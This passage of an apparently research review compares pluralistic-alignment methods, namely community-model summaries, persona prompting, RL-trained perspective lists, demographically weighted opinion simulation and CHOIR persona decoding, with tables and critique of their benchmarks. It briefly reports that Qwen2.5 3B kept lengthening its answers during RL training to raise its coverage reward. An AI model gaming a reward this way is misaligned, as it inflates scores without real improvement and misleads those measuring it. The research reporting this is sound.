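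Feng and colleagues warn that an unbalanced or badly designed pool might reinforce stereotypes or introduce biases, and that someone could add a model trained on a hateful community's posts. Both problems would be hard to spot in a summary that doesn't attribute its views. The choice of pool also acts as a hidden weighting. A developer who includes four models from one political side and one from the other skews the comments before the main model receives them. A single model for Asia has to represent both Japan and India, which makes generalisations that fit neither more likely.

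### Plain prompting on health questions

A later test by other researchers was much less favourable. In *VITAL*, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) assembled a benchmark of health questions on which people's values conflict, such as vaccination and organ donation. Using the same community models and coverage measure on 1,649 situations, they compared Modular Pluralism with a single sentence telling the main model to make sure its response "reflects diverse values and perspectives".

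The table shows the percentage of values covered by the chat version of each main model, and the average number of sentences in its answers.

| Main model | No instruction | Diversity instruction | Summary of comments | Sentences with instruction | Sentences in summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.4 | 11.3 | 7.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 38.6 | 40.6 | 22.2 | 17.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.4 | 34.4 | 22.3 | 12.6 | 10.0 |
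| Llama 3 8B | 18.9 | 27.4 | 24.5 | 13.1 | 10.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 19.4 | 33.0 | 14.8 | 15.3 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.3 | 29.4 | 25.1 | 12.7 | 9.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 20.8 | 23.7 | 18.3 | 11.3 | 9.8 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 32.2 | 18.1 | 11.6 | 5.2 |

With the one-sentence instruction, all eight models covered more values than they did when summarising the community models' comments. Even without the instruction, seven of the eight covered more values alone than as summarisers. Human judges and GPT-4 also compared answers to 100 of the questions. Neither clearly preferred the summaries, though the humans rated them more favourably against the instructed answers than GPT-4 did.

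Length explains some of the gap, because the summaries were shorter on every model and each extra sentence is another chance to match a value. Dividing coverage by the number of sentences puts the summaries ahead on six of the eight models. But that calculation favours short answers, because later sentences tend to repeat earlier ones. A fair comparison would hold length constant, which Shetty and colleagues didn't do.

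Shetty and colleagues found that many of the values were lost when the main model summarised the comments. The six comments together covered 47.84% of the values, whereas the final summaries covered only 15% to 25%. Part of this drop is again due to length, because the comments contain more sentences. Shetty and colleagues also attribute it to the main model's bias towards comments in certain positions and its limited ability to summarise.

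Other values were already missing from the community models' comments. On the question of donating a kidney when one has only one, ChatGPT's summary omitted autonomy and religious belief, and none of the comments had mentioned either. The answer written under the diversity instruction did mention religion, along with unequal access to healthcare. Covering more values did not ensure good advice, since neither answer, as printed, points out that giving away one's only kidney would leave the donor dependent on dialysis or a transplant.

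Shetty and colleagues also tried replacing the community models with persona prompts. They wrote 60 health-related roles, such as a community health worker, and had GPT-4o choose the six most relevant to each situation. Mistral 7B then commented in each chosen role. These comments covered 44.16% of the values, nearly as many as the trained community models' comments, and using ten roles raised coverage to 49.37%. Training on community text may still make a model more faithful to a particular community, but it did little to widen the range of values covered.

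### Healthcare personas built from roles

*Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea of roles into a system called EthosAgents. For each situation, DeepSeek-R1 invents six personas, each with a name, a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a stakeholder role. One example is a "Public Health Steward", a utilitarian who values collective wellbeing. Qwen2.5 7B writes a comment of about 180 words as each persona, and the main model summarises the six comments.

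EthosAgents covered more of VITAL's values than Modular Pluralism on all seven main models tested. With Qwen2.5 7B as the main model, EthosAgents covered 44.3% and Modular Pluralism 22.3%. But Zhong and colleagues left the one-sentence diversity instruction out of their comparison. According to VITAL's figures, that instruction does better than EthosAgents on four of the seven models: Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 13B and ChatGPT. Of the other three, Qwen2.5 14B is uncertain, because the instruction scored 29.4% and Zhong and colleagues report both 42.7% and 25.5% for EthosAgents with the same model writing the comments.

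Much of the gain comes from using a single persona, before any viewpoints are merged. With Qwen2.5 7B, one persona produced 38.0% coverage, compared with 32.4% for the model alone. Three personas brought it to 43.7%, and six to 44.3%. The wording of the prompt may have helped, since each persona has to include two or three core moral values and the relevant rights or duties, and the benchmark's answer key is divided into values, rights and duties.

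Building personas from roles avoids assigning opinions to people because of their race or religion, but the resulting answers can't be said to represent a population. A role such as Public Health Steward doesn't match any group that can be surveyed, so there is no subgroup error to measure. The system can show different views on a question, but it provides no evidence about who holds them.

### Training one model to present several views

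Fu and colleagues train a single model, instead of using separate personas, to list several perspectives on a question and then summarise them in prose. They started from the dataset behind Value Kaleidoscope, removed repeated perspectives and made sure every situation had at least five. The model first learned the format from 16,000 examples written by Qwen3 14B.

The next stage was reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that earn a higher reward. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. An answer earns up to 1.5 points for covering the reference perspectives, up to 0.3 for avoiding repetition and up to 0.2 for correct formatting. A similarity model matches each listed perspective with at most one reference, so a vague sentence can't earn credit for several references.

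Without the reward for avoiding repetition, Qwen2.5 3B kept lengthening its answers during training to raise its coverage. Adding the reward stabilised their length. The final summaries from the three smallest trained models averaged 314 to 349 tokens, excluding the list of perspectives that precedes them, compared with 784 for Modular Pluralism.

Fu and colleagues ran two main tests of coverage. The first used held-out situations from their own dataset and measured the average probability that an answer entailed a reference perspective, so its scores aren't comparable with VITAL's percentages. The second, OP-Bench, has 60 questions with opinions written by real people, grouped into clusters of similar views. Its score is the share of clusters that an answer represents, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

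| System | Own dataset | OP-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, trained | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3 8B, prompted for several perspectives | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| gpt-oss-20b, prompted for several perspectives | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted for several perspectives | 39.2 | 0.441 |
| Modular Pluralism with Qwen3 14B | 39.2 | 0.389 |

On the paper's own dataset, the trained Qwen3 8B scored 8 points higher than both Modular Pluralism and GPT-5.4. On real people's opinions, GPT-5.4 came first, and the trained Qwen3 8B was only slightly ahead of gpt-oss-20b. The trained 3-billion-parameter model fell from second place to fifth, behind Modular Pluralism. Part of what it learned seems to be how to reproduce the dataset's style of perspective, which transfers only partly to opinions people express in their own words.

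Some of the trained models' perspectives show why validity matters. When asked about stealing from a corrupt government to repay the people it robbed, one model listed 13 perspectives, including the concern that the theft might invade officials' privacy. On this dataset, an answer gets credit for naming a right to privacy if the reference list contains one, whether or not anybody would object to the theft on those grounds.

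Modular Pluralism did better in Fu and colleagues' study than in VITAL, where a simple instruction beat it. Fu and colleagues used a newer summariser and told it to make each sentence convey a different perspective, which wasn't part of the original instruction. They didn't report how Qwen3 14B performs with a similar instruction and no comments, so we can't tell from their results how much the six community models contributed.

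The OP-Bench scores also come from a modified test. In the original, the judge assesses whether a person would feel that the whole answer represents their view. Fu and colleagues thought this would penalise answers that present several views, so they had the judge check whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's opinion. An answer can pass by giving that opinion one sentence in ten, which may be enough for an overview, but the modified test doesn't show whether the person would feel represented.

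## Demographic Pluralism: averaging the predicted opinions of many groups

Demographic Pluralism predicts what share of a country's population would choose each answer to a survey question, instead of producing a written overview. Wu and colleagues at Amazon designed it for questions that no survey has asked yet, so it uses public demographic statistics but no data about people's opinions.

### From a survey question to a distribution

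In one of the paper's examples, Belgians are asked whether Germany has too much, too little or about the right amount of influence in the European Union. The system always divides people by gender and age, with only two age bands, 15 to 64 and 65 or over. A language model then picks whichever of education, religion and ethnicity seem relevant to the question, and here it picked education and religion.

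Next, the system lists every combination of these traits and estimates each group's share of the population by multiplying the shares of its traits:

raw weight of group i = P(trait 1) × P(trait 2) × …

A language model discards the combinations it classifies as unlikely to exist, and the system divides the remaining weights by their total so that they add up to 1. For the Belgian question, 29 groups remained. The largest, at 11.7%, was Christian men aged 15 to 64 with a tertiary education.

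For each group, Mistral 7B invents a persona and writes one to three short opinions that such a person might hold. The persona for the largest group is Pieter, a churchgoing software engineer in Brussels. One of his two opinions is that Germany dominates decisions and neglects smaller countries. The other is that Germany's influence is about right. A model then answers the survey question once for each opinion. Its probability for option o, given opinion j of group i, is P_ij(o).

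The system averages twice. If group i has m_i opinions, the group's distribution is

D_i(o) = (1/m_i) × Σ_j P_ij(o),

and the merged answer is a linear pool of the n groups,

P(o) = Σ_i v_i × D_i(o).

Wu and colleagues compare three choices for the weights v_i, where w_i is the group's estimated share of the population:

- **Population weighting:** v_i = w_i
- **Equal weighting:** v_i = 1/n
- **Inverse weighting:** v_i = (1 − w_i)/(n − 1)

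Giving every opinion within a group the same weight is a strong assumption. The prompt tells the model to write distinct opinions, so a rare opinion counts as much as a common one. For non-religious Belgian men with a tertiary education, a third of the group's weight goes to the view that Germany has too little influence because more populous EU members overshadow it, even though Germany has the largest population in the EU.

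### Why multiplying shares gives the wrong group sizes

Multiplying the shares is correct only if the traits are independent, and ethnicity and religion clearly aren't. In the 2021 census of England and Wales, 2.7% of people were Pakistani and about 93% of them were Muslim, according to the encyclopedia article *British Pakistanis*. Muslims made up 6.5% of the whole population and Christians 46.2%, according to The News International's *Muslim population grows rapidly in England*.

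| Group | Estimate from multiplying | Real share |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistani Muslims | 2.7% × 6.5% = 0.18% | 2.7% × 93% = 2.5% |
| Pakistani Christians | 2.7% × 46.2% = 1.25% | at most 2.7% × 7% = 0.19% |

The estimate for Pakistani Muslims is about 14 times too small, and the method would give Pakistani Christians seven times the weight of Pakistani Muslims. Removing the Pakistani Christian group as implausible wouldn't fix this. Rescaling multiplies all the remaining weights by the same factor, so most of the removed weight would go to the country's largest groups rather than to Pakistani Muslims.

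The Belgian example contains a similar error. Its weights imply that 46% of people over 65 have a tertiary education, the same share as among people of working age. The real figure is almost certainly lower, since university was much less common when the older group was young.

Synthetic populations can look sound despite such errors, because each trait taken alone occurs at the right rate. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, compared a million synthetic Korean personas from the chip company NVIDIA with official statistics. Age, sex and province matched closely. But NVIDIA's documentation states that sex, income, education and field of study influence a persona's occupation independently. Consistent with this, women's share of male-dominated occupations was two to three times the official figure, although the size of the gap depends on how one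 classifies the job titles.

A joint table, which gives the real share of each combination, avoids the problem. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) divides a population by type of residence, age, income and ethnicity, with a known weight for each combination. It can therefore simulate extra members of rare groups to improve their estimates, then restore the correct proportions. Wu and colleagues multiplied single-trait shares because those were the only statistics available in a common form for all their countries, and they acknowledge that this doesn't recover the true size of each combination.

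### What the plausibility filter removes

The filter is meant to remove combinations that appear only because of the independence assumption. A model classifies each combination as likely or not likely to exist in the country's real population. Across the main dataset, the filter removed 49% of the combinations that were possible under the public statistics.

In the Belgian example, the filter removed every Muslim group aged 65 or over and every Muslim group with a tertiary education, although such people plainly exist. The original weights put Muslims at 5.9% of the population, and the filter reduced this to 2.5%. It removed only 4.3% of the total weight, but Muslim groups made up about four-fifths of that. It kept every Christian and non-religious group.

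Wu and colleagues warn that the filter can exclude valid minority combinations, but they don't measure how often it does. The error is hard to notice in the results because losing a group of 1% or 2% barely changes a national distribution. Similarly, a version that uses less compute beat Modular Pluralism by 8% to 21% in most settings, despite keeping only the five opinions with the greatest weight. In Belgium, those five would probably all come from Christians of working age.

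### Results on four models

The main test used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of questions from the World Values Survey and Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Survey, with the real distribution of answers in each country. It has 28,763 question-country pairs covering 131 countries. Wu and colleagues report separate results for the 1,676 pairs about health and the environment that form the survey part of VITAL.

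The table shows Jensen–Shannon distances from the real answers, calculated with natural logarithms. In the "direct" column, the model knows only the country.

| Model and dataset | Direct | Modular Pluralism | Population weighting | Equal weighting | Inverse weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, GlobalOpinionQA | 0.3224 | 0.3292 | 0.2884 | 0.2869 | 0.2870 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini, GlobalOpinionQA | 0.4178 | 0.3366 | 0.2749 | 0.2669 | 0.2670 |
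| Qwen2.5 7B, GlobalOpinionQA | 0.3906 | 0.3551 | 0.2750 | 0.2681 | 0.2682 |
| Qwen3 14B, GlobalOpinionQA | 0.4076 | 0.3369 | 0.2835 | 0.2757 | 0.2758 |
| Mistral 7B, VITAL | 0.3645 | 0.3574 | 0.3275 | 0.3276 | 0.3275 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini, VITAL | 0.3925 | 0.3226 | 0.2843 | 0.2808 | 0.2815 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, VITAL | 0.3576 | 0.3462 | 0.2588 | 0.2547 | 0.2553 |
| Qwen3 14B, VITAL | 0.3412 | 0.3044 | 0.2461 | 0.2386 | 0.2394 |

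The best version of Demographic Pluralism reduced the distance by 8.4% to 26.4% compared with the averaging version of Modular Pluralism. Asking a single model to reason through several demographic viewpoints before answering was worse than asking directly in seven of the eight cases.

Here too, some of the improvement may come just from spreading probability across the options. In one of the paper's examples, Pakistanis were asked whether protecting the environment should have priority even if it slows growth and some jobs are lost. 30% completely agreed, 30% mostly agreed, 23% mostly disagreed and 16% completely disagreed. Demographic Pluralism predicted 28%, 32%, 23% and 17%, a distance of 0.019 from the survey result, compared with 0.169 for asking directly and 0.177 for Modular Pluralism. But giving each option 25% would have had a distance of about 0.09, roughly half that of the other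 two methods. Wu and colleagues don't report how an equal split scores over the whole dataset.

Some evidence suggests that the system does more than flatten the predictions. With Mistral 7B, the distance also fell from 0.35 to 0.32 on questions where more than 60% of real respondents chose the same option. On those questions, the predicted share for the two most popular options rose from 74% to 77%, whereas flattening should usually have lowered it.

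Training on real survey data can do better still, at least on one model. A 2025 method by Yong Cao and colleagues, which trains a model on real answer distributions, scored 0.217 on held-out questions with Mistral 7B, compared with 0.292 for Demographic Pluralism (lower is better). Demographic Pluralism did better on the other three models, but Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.539 after the training, much worse than its 0.394 without it. That result looks more like a failed training run than a fair test of what survey data can add.

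### Why the weighting made so little difference

Equal weighting had the lowest distance in seven of the eight cases, but it beat population weighting by at most 0.008. The whole system beat Modular Pluralism by between 0.030 and 0.092.

Inverse weighting was never more than 0.0008 from equal weighting, and its formula explains why. Subtracting one merged answer from the other gives

inverse − equal = (equal − population)/(n − 1).

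Inverse weighting therefore moves the result slightly further from the population-weighted average than equal weighting does. The average question had about 32 groups. If population weighting gave 60% for an option and equal weighting gave 53%, inverse weighting with 32 groups would give 53 − 7/31, or about 52.8%. With only two groups, inverse weighting would swap their weights, which is a drastic change. With n groups, no weight can exceed 1/(n − 1), so the effect is small when there are many groups.

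The largest and smallest Belgian groups show the same thing:

| Group | Population weighting | Equal weighting | Inverse weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 11.7% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Smallest | 0.016% | 3.4% | 3.6% |

The experiment in effect compared two rules, neither of which strongly favored small groups. Despite its name, the "inverse" rule did not use weights proportional to 1/w_i, which would have given the smallest Belgian group about 78% of all the influence, an undesirable result.

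Population weighting and equal weighting give similar results when the groups' predicted answers are similar. In the Pakistani example, the two working-age groups average 26%, 34%, 22% and 17% for the four options, and the two older groups average 28%, 31%, 25% and 16%. Most of the disagreement in this example is within groups. The two opinions written for a 25-year-old salesman, for instance, gave an 88% and a 28% chance of agreeing.

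### Why population weighting did slightly worse

Wu and colleagues attribute the result to prediction accuracy. With Qwen2.5 7B, groups with more weight tended to have larger errors, so population weighting gave more influence to worse predictions. The relationship is weak, with rank correlations between weight and error ranging from −0.006 for GlobalOpinionQA's high-income countries to 0.137 for VITAL's middle tier. There, the third of groups with the most weight had errors 20.5% higher than the third with the least.

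This analysis also doesn't measure subgroup error. It compares each group's prediction with the answers of the whole country, so a correct prediction for a group with unusual views counts as a large error. Two other explanations seem at least as plausible. The population weights are wrong wherever traits are correlated, and equal weighting doesn't use them. Equal weighting also effectively averages over more groups, so more of the random error cancels. In Belgium, the population weights for the 29 groups are so uneven that they reduce random error only about as much as an equal average of 16 groups would.

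Whatever the cause, the result concerns prediction errors and is not evidence that equal weighting is fairer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one group makes up 80% of a country's population and another 20%, and that 70% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller one would answer "yes". The true national share of "yes" answers is then 60%.

| Predictions for the two groups | Population weighting | Equal weighting |
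|---|---|---|
| Correct: 70% and 20% | 60% | 45% |
| Larger group wrong: 95% and 20% | 80% | 57.5% |

With correct predictions, population weighting is exactly right and equal weighting is off by 15 points. Equal weighting does better in the second row only because it gives less influence to the bad prediction, so a better model could reverse the ranking. The test also scores every rule by how closely it reproduces the national distribution, so it can't show whether small groups should have more influence than their share of the population gives them. Wu and colleagues say that equal weighting is not a universal fairness rule.

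Under equal weighting, people's influence also depends on how the system divides them into groups. Muslims made up four of the 29 Belgian groups, so equal weighting gave them 13.8% of the influence, more than twice their estimated share of the population. People over 65 made up 13 groups and received 45%, compared with 24% under population weighting.

### Which parts of the system help

Wu and colleagues tested three versions of the system, each with one part removed. The first wrote several opinions per country without demographic groups. The second kept the groups but wrote only one opinion for each. The third used all five traits for every question instead of choosing the relevant ones. The table gives the distances, with groups weighted equally where groups were used.

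| Model and dataset | Full system | No groups | One opinion per group | All traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, GlobalOpinionQA | 0.287 | 0.302 | 0.306 | 0.289 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini, GlobalOpinionQA | 0.267 | 0.311 | 0.340 | 0.278 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GlobalOpinionQA | 0.268 | 0.306 | 0.385 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3 14B, GlobalOpinionQA | 0.276 | 0.315 | 0.396 | 0.289 |
| Mistral 7B, VITAL | 0.328 | 0.325 | 0.275 | 0.348 |
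| Phi-3.5 Mini, VITAL | 0.281 | 0.320 | 0.318 | 0.398 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, VITAL | 0.255 | 0.299 | 0.336 | 0.353 |
| Qwen3 14B, VITAL | 0.239 | 0.283 | 0.327 | 0.350 |

On GlobalOpinionQA, writing only one opinion per group reduced accuracy the most on every model. Writing several opinions with no demographic information worked better than writing one opinion for every demographic group. Including the groups still helps in seven of the eight cases, but much of the system's accuracy on general questions comes from asking for differing opinions, regardless of whose they are.

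On the health and environment questions, using all five traits was the most harmful change. This result is hard to reconcile with a separate test on a subset of those questions. In that test, adding education, religion and ethnicity to age and gender reduced Qwen2.5 7B's distance by 0.200. Wu and colleagues caution that the two tests aren't directly comparable. A reduction that large would mean age and gender alone had performed very badly on the subset.

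Using Qwen3 32B instead of Mistral 7B to write the personas and opinions did not help either. The texts were richer and more varied, but the distance rose from 0.268 to 0.279 on GlobalOpinionQA and from 0.255 to 0.310 on VITAL. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the structure of the system matters more than the wording. It also suggests that the predictions' accuracy doesn't come from detailed knowledge of each group. On VITAL, changing the model that wrote the texts affected the distance far more than changing the weights did.

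### Comparing the groups with real respondents

A national total can be accurate even when the group predictions are wrong, because their errors can cancel out. Wu and colleagues therefore also checked the groups directly. From the individual records of the two surveys, they collected the answers of respondents who matched each simulated group's traits. They obtained real distributions for 724,395 of 917,876 groups, or 79%. The rest were in 17 countries that have no public records.

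With Qwen2.5 7B and equal weighting, the average subgroup error was a distance of 0.267, compared to 0.381 with one opinion per group. This 30% improvement is close to the 33% improvement in the national predictions for the same countries, so the better national scores don't come only from subgroup errors cancelling out when averaged.

The comparison does not show whether the system captures differences between groups. Both versions used the same demographic groups, so the gain is due to having several opinions in each group. A system that gave every group in a country the same, more spread-out prediction might improve by a similar amount. One could test this by giving each group the prediction for the whole country and checking whether the subgroup error rises. Many of the real distributions must also be noisy, since a national survey of one or two thousand people contains few respondents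 in most of these groups.

### Learning the weights from data

Where some real answers exist, a system can choose weights that reproduce them, without using population shares. *Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate up to 300 simulated respondents per survey, varying traits such as ideology and cognitive biases. A regression then found weights that made their combined answers match the real results on most of each survey's questions, with a penalty that pushed many weights to zero. On the remaining questions, the mean squared error across 14 American surveys was 0.014, compared with 0.029 when the same regression was applied to a pool of personas based on census data.

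The weights mattered much more here than they did for Demographic Pluralism. On a survey about science, replacing the learned weights with a plain average raised the error from 0.0087 to 0.0332. But a learned weight doesn't measure a group's size, because it also compensates for the model's mistakes. Respondents generated for the United States, with weights refitted to some of Hong Kong's answers, predicted the rest better overall than respondents generated for Hong Kong did. But the Hong Kong respondents did better more often on questions where the two societies differ.

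Wu and colleagues ran this method on their four small models across 19 countries. It scored between 0.290 and 0.360, while Demographic Pluralism scored between 0.265 and 0.291. That comparison used weaker models than Gemini and only 35% of the questions for training, so it doesn't show which approach is better with more survey data.

Weights can also depend on the question. *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation* (Bui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network to set each persona's weight from the text of the request. For an art-house film, for example, it could give more weight to critics than to casual viewers. The system draws one persona at random according to these weights, adds a randomly chosen example of a real text, and has Llama 3 8B write a single response. On collections of reviews and news articles, its output resembled the human texts more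 closely than the output of other prompting methods did. The network learns from posted texts, so people who post more get more weight.

Learned weights also reproduce any prejudice in the target answers. Using Qwen-turbo, Guan, Lin and colleagues (*MPF*, 2025) fitted weights for five attitudes, such as optimistic and critical, to match the sentiment of chosen target answers about universities. When those answers imitated recruiters who favour prestigious universities, the weights concentrated on the optimistic attitude for top universities and on the cautious or critical attitude for lower-ranked ones.

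Another option is to correct each group's prediction before averaging. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, trained regressions that turn a model's predicted distribution into one closer to the real answers. Across 15 models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.2 90B, this improved agreement with real groups by 16.3% on average, though it made the predictions worse for some groups. Adding demographic traits to the prompt gave no consistent gain. If population weighting does badly because the predictions for large groups are poor, correcting those predictions is a more direct remedy than reducing the groups' influence.

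### From a distribution to one answer

Demographic Pluralism produces a distribution of opinions, but a chatbot usually has to give one answer. The simplest method is to choose the option with the largest share. For the Pakistani question that is "mostly agree", with a predicted 32%. This restores plurality rule, even though about two-thirds of the predicted population chose something else. The 40% who would disagree have no effect on the answer, however accurately the system estimated their share. A tiny prediction error can also change the answer, since "completely agree" and "mostly agree" were tied at 30% in the real survey.

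Drawing an answer at random from the distribution represents each view in proportion to its share over many conversations. But 17% of users would receive only "completely disagree", and two users asking the same question would get the same answer just 26% of the time. Random drawing may suit a simulated survey, but it is a poor way to advise someone or make a decision that applies to everyone.

Guan and colleagues also tried a compromise: the system draws three responses at random, and a model combines them into one balanced text. With the Pakistani distribution, none of the three draws would be "completely disagree" in 57% of cases, so the final text would usually have no source for that view. With more draws, the view would be more likely to appear among them, but the model could still leave it out of the final text.

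The system could instead show the user the whole distribution. This keeps every predicted share, but the result looks like an opinion poll even though no one was surveyed. Wu and colleagues warn against using their estimates in place of a survey.

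## CHOIR: combining personas word by word

The systems described so far merge ratings, texts or distributions that each persona has already finished. *CHOIR* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) merges earlier, each time the model chooses the next word of its answer. It also uses demographic personas for a different purpose, to get more arithmetic and common-sense questions right rather than to represent people's opinions.

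### The pronoun experiment

The idea came from a test of Llama 3.2 1B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school arithmetic problems. Dong and colleagues told the model to answer as a construction worker petitioning for "his" sibling's immigration case, then changed "his" to "her". Accuracy barely changed, from 29.4% to 29.5%. But the model solved 315 problems with both pronouns, 73 only with "his", and 74 only with "her", so changing one pronoun changed the result on 147 problems, or 11% of the set.

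Dong and colleagues see a use for this kind of variation, which researchers usually treat as a bias to remove. Two versions that fail on different problems could correct each other. With a perfect rule for choosing between these two, the model would solve 462 problems (35.0%), still fewer than the 37.4% it solved with no persona. The persona prompt probably explains the low scores, since it tells the model to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities". With the persona of a mathematics professor, accuracy was between 41.2% and 42.5%. Changing the occupation therefore changed accuracy by about 12 points, compared with at most 1.6 points for changing the pronoun.

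It is also unclear whether gender had anything to do with the 147 changes. Language models often change their answers after trivial edits. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reworded GSM8K problems without changing their meaning or using personas. For Llama 3.1 8B, the majority result across the rewordings differed from the result for the original wording on 10.6% of problems, although accuracy fell by only 1.1 points. For Qwen3 1.7B, which is closer in size to the model in the pronoun test, the results differed on 11.4% of problems.

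Smaller edits can have as large an effect. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) replaced the names of the characters in GSM8K problems, which turned a right answer into a wrong one on 23.5% of problems for Llama 3 8B and 18.2% for Qwen2.5 7B. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026), suppressing a single inert word of the prompt changed Qwen3.5 4B's final answer on 23.0% of the problems where the researchers tried it.

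The pronoun effect is probably more than computational noise. *Exact on Paper* (2026) found that sending the same GSM8K problems to a model in a different order changed only 1.3% to 1.6% of the results. But Dong and colleagues don't report comparing the pronoun swap with an equally small edit that has no demographic meaning, which would be needed to attribute the effect to gender.

### How the scores are combined

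CHOIR starts with one persona and varies a single trait. There are three variants each for gender, race and religion, and two each for disability and age. The model writes a separate chain of reasoning as each variant. The merging happens afterwards, when the model has to complete a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". For each token of the answer, the method then does the following:

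1. The model scores every possible next token, once under each persona prompt and once without a persona.
2. The method records each persona's confidence, which is the probability of its most likely token.
3. Each persona receives a weight that is lower the further its confidence lies from the average.
4. The method multiplies each set of scores by its weight, adds them up and chooses the token with the highest total. Every persona then continues from that token.

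If c_i is the confidence of persona i and c̄ is the average confidence, the persona's weight is

w_i = 1 − |c_i − c̄|.

Adding the scores works like a logarithmic pool. A model converts its raw score z(o) for token o into a probability by computing e^z(o) and dividing by the total for all tokens. A raw score is therefore the logarithm of the probability plus a constant that is the same for every token. Adding weighted logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities after raising each to the power of its weight:

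merged P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^w₁ × P₂(o)^w₂ × …

In a logarithmic pool, the weights also add up to 1. Rescaling them makes the merged distribution more or less peaked but doesn't change how the tokens rank, so CHOIR chooses the same token as a logarithmic pool with the same relative weights. A single persona can rule out a token by giving it a probability near zero, even if the others favour it.

In this invented example, three personas choose between answers A and B with confidences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, which average 0.8. The last column shows each persona's contribution to the total, calculated as its weight times the natural logarithm of P(A)/P(B).

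| Persona | P(A) | P(B) | Confidence | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | +1.98 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −1.98 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.32 |

The total is +0.32, which gives A a probability of 58%. The first two personas contradict each other completely, yet they get the same weight because they are equally sure. The third, whose view lies between theirs, gets the lowest weight. The formula weights personas by how sure they are and has no term for agreement. Dong and colleagues nevertheless describe CHOIR as balancing agreement and divergence, and *Persona-Infused Dynamic Collaborative Decoding*, an earlier presentation of the method, describes the weights as depending partly on each persona's alignment with the others.

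Age and disability each have only two personas, which are always equally far from their average. If the method averages over the personas alone, as in this example, the two always get the same weight.

The method also adds the scores of the persona-free model, which the example leaves out. By default, this model's weight is one less than the number of personas, so 2 when there are three. If it gave B a probability of 0.7, it would contribute −1.69, and the probability of A would fall from 58% to 20%. When the personas' scores cancel out, the answer depends only on the persona-free model.

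### Accuracy compared with voting

Dong and colleagues tested seven Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of arithmetic problems and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved. Without a persona, the model solved 73.2%.

| Trait varied | Number of personas | Persona average | Majority vote | CHOIR |
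|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 3 | 76.9 | 79.4 | 82.1 |
| Race | 3 | 70.2 | 76.8 | 81.1 |
| Religion | 3 | 72.2 | 80.5 | 82.6 |
| Disability | 2 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 77.6 |
| Age | 2 | 67.1 | 67.6 | 78.4 |

CHOIR beat both the persona-free model and the majority vote for every trait. Its advantage over voting was 11 to 13 points with two personas but 2 to 4 points with three. When two personas disagree, the tie is broken at random, so the vote's expected accuracy is the average of their individual accuracies. The largest gains in the table therefore come from comparisons in which voting couldn't help.

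CHOIR also has an advantage over the vote because it includes the persona-free model. When Dong and colleagues removed that model in the gender test, CHOIR's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 79.3%, almost the same as the 79.4% from voting. So merging the personas by confidence did no better in this test than counting their answers. A fairer comparison would give the persona-free model a vote too.

Results on other datasets varied. On MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 93.1% with CHOIR and 84.0% with a majority vote. On CommonsenseQA, the same model averaged 55.5% with personas, and CHOIR raised this to 71.6%. The model scored 67.8% without a persona, so most of that increase was a recovery of accuracy lost by adding personas.

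With Qwen2.5 7B, CHOIR barely beat the strongest baseline on CommonsenseQA, although it beat the majority vote by 11.3 points. The strongest baseline must therefore have been the persona-free model. Some of the gains with Ministral 8B were also close to zero. On GSM8K, Ministral did best when the persona-free model had a weight of 4, the highest tested, which suggests that the personas added little.

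The first version of the paper reports headline relative gains of up to 26.4% for one demographic trait and 19.2% on average. These figures match the results of Qwen2.5 7B on SingleEq, one of the arithmetic sets. The version published at the ACL conference (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports lower figures of 20.1% and 15.1%.

The baselines in the 2025 experiments were also unusually weak. Faghih and colleagues tested two of the same models on 989 GSM8K problems without personas or merging. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.9% and Qwen2.5 7B solved 91.0%. With CHOIR, averaged over the five traits, Llama solved 80.3% of the full set and Qwen solved 65.0%. The prompts differed, and Dong and colleagues limited models of this size to 256 tokens, which may have cut off some chains of reasoning before they reached an answer. If so, merging several chains could help simply because one of them finished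 within the limit.

It is doubtful whether CHOIR's gains would carry over to stronger models. Dong and colleagues found that its lead over voting generally held up or grew with model size, but they tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters. Larger models may leave less variation to exploit. In the rewording tests, the result changed on only 4.1% of GSM8K problems for Qwen3 32B and 3.1% for GPT-4.1. CHOIR also requires a model's full next-token scores, which companies usually don't provide for their private models. With three personas, CHOIR took 24.6 seconds per problem, compared with 8.2 for a single chain of reasoning.

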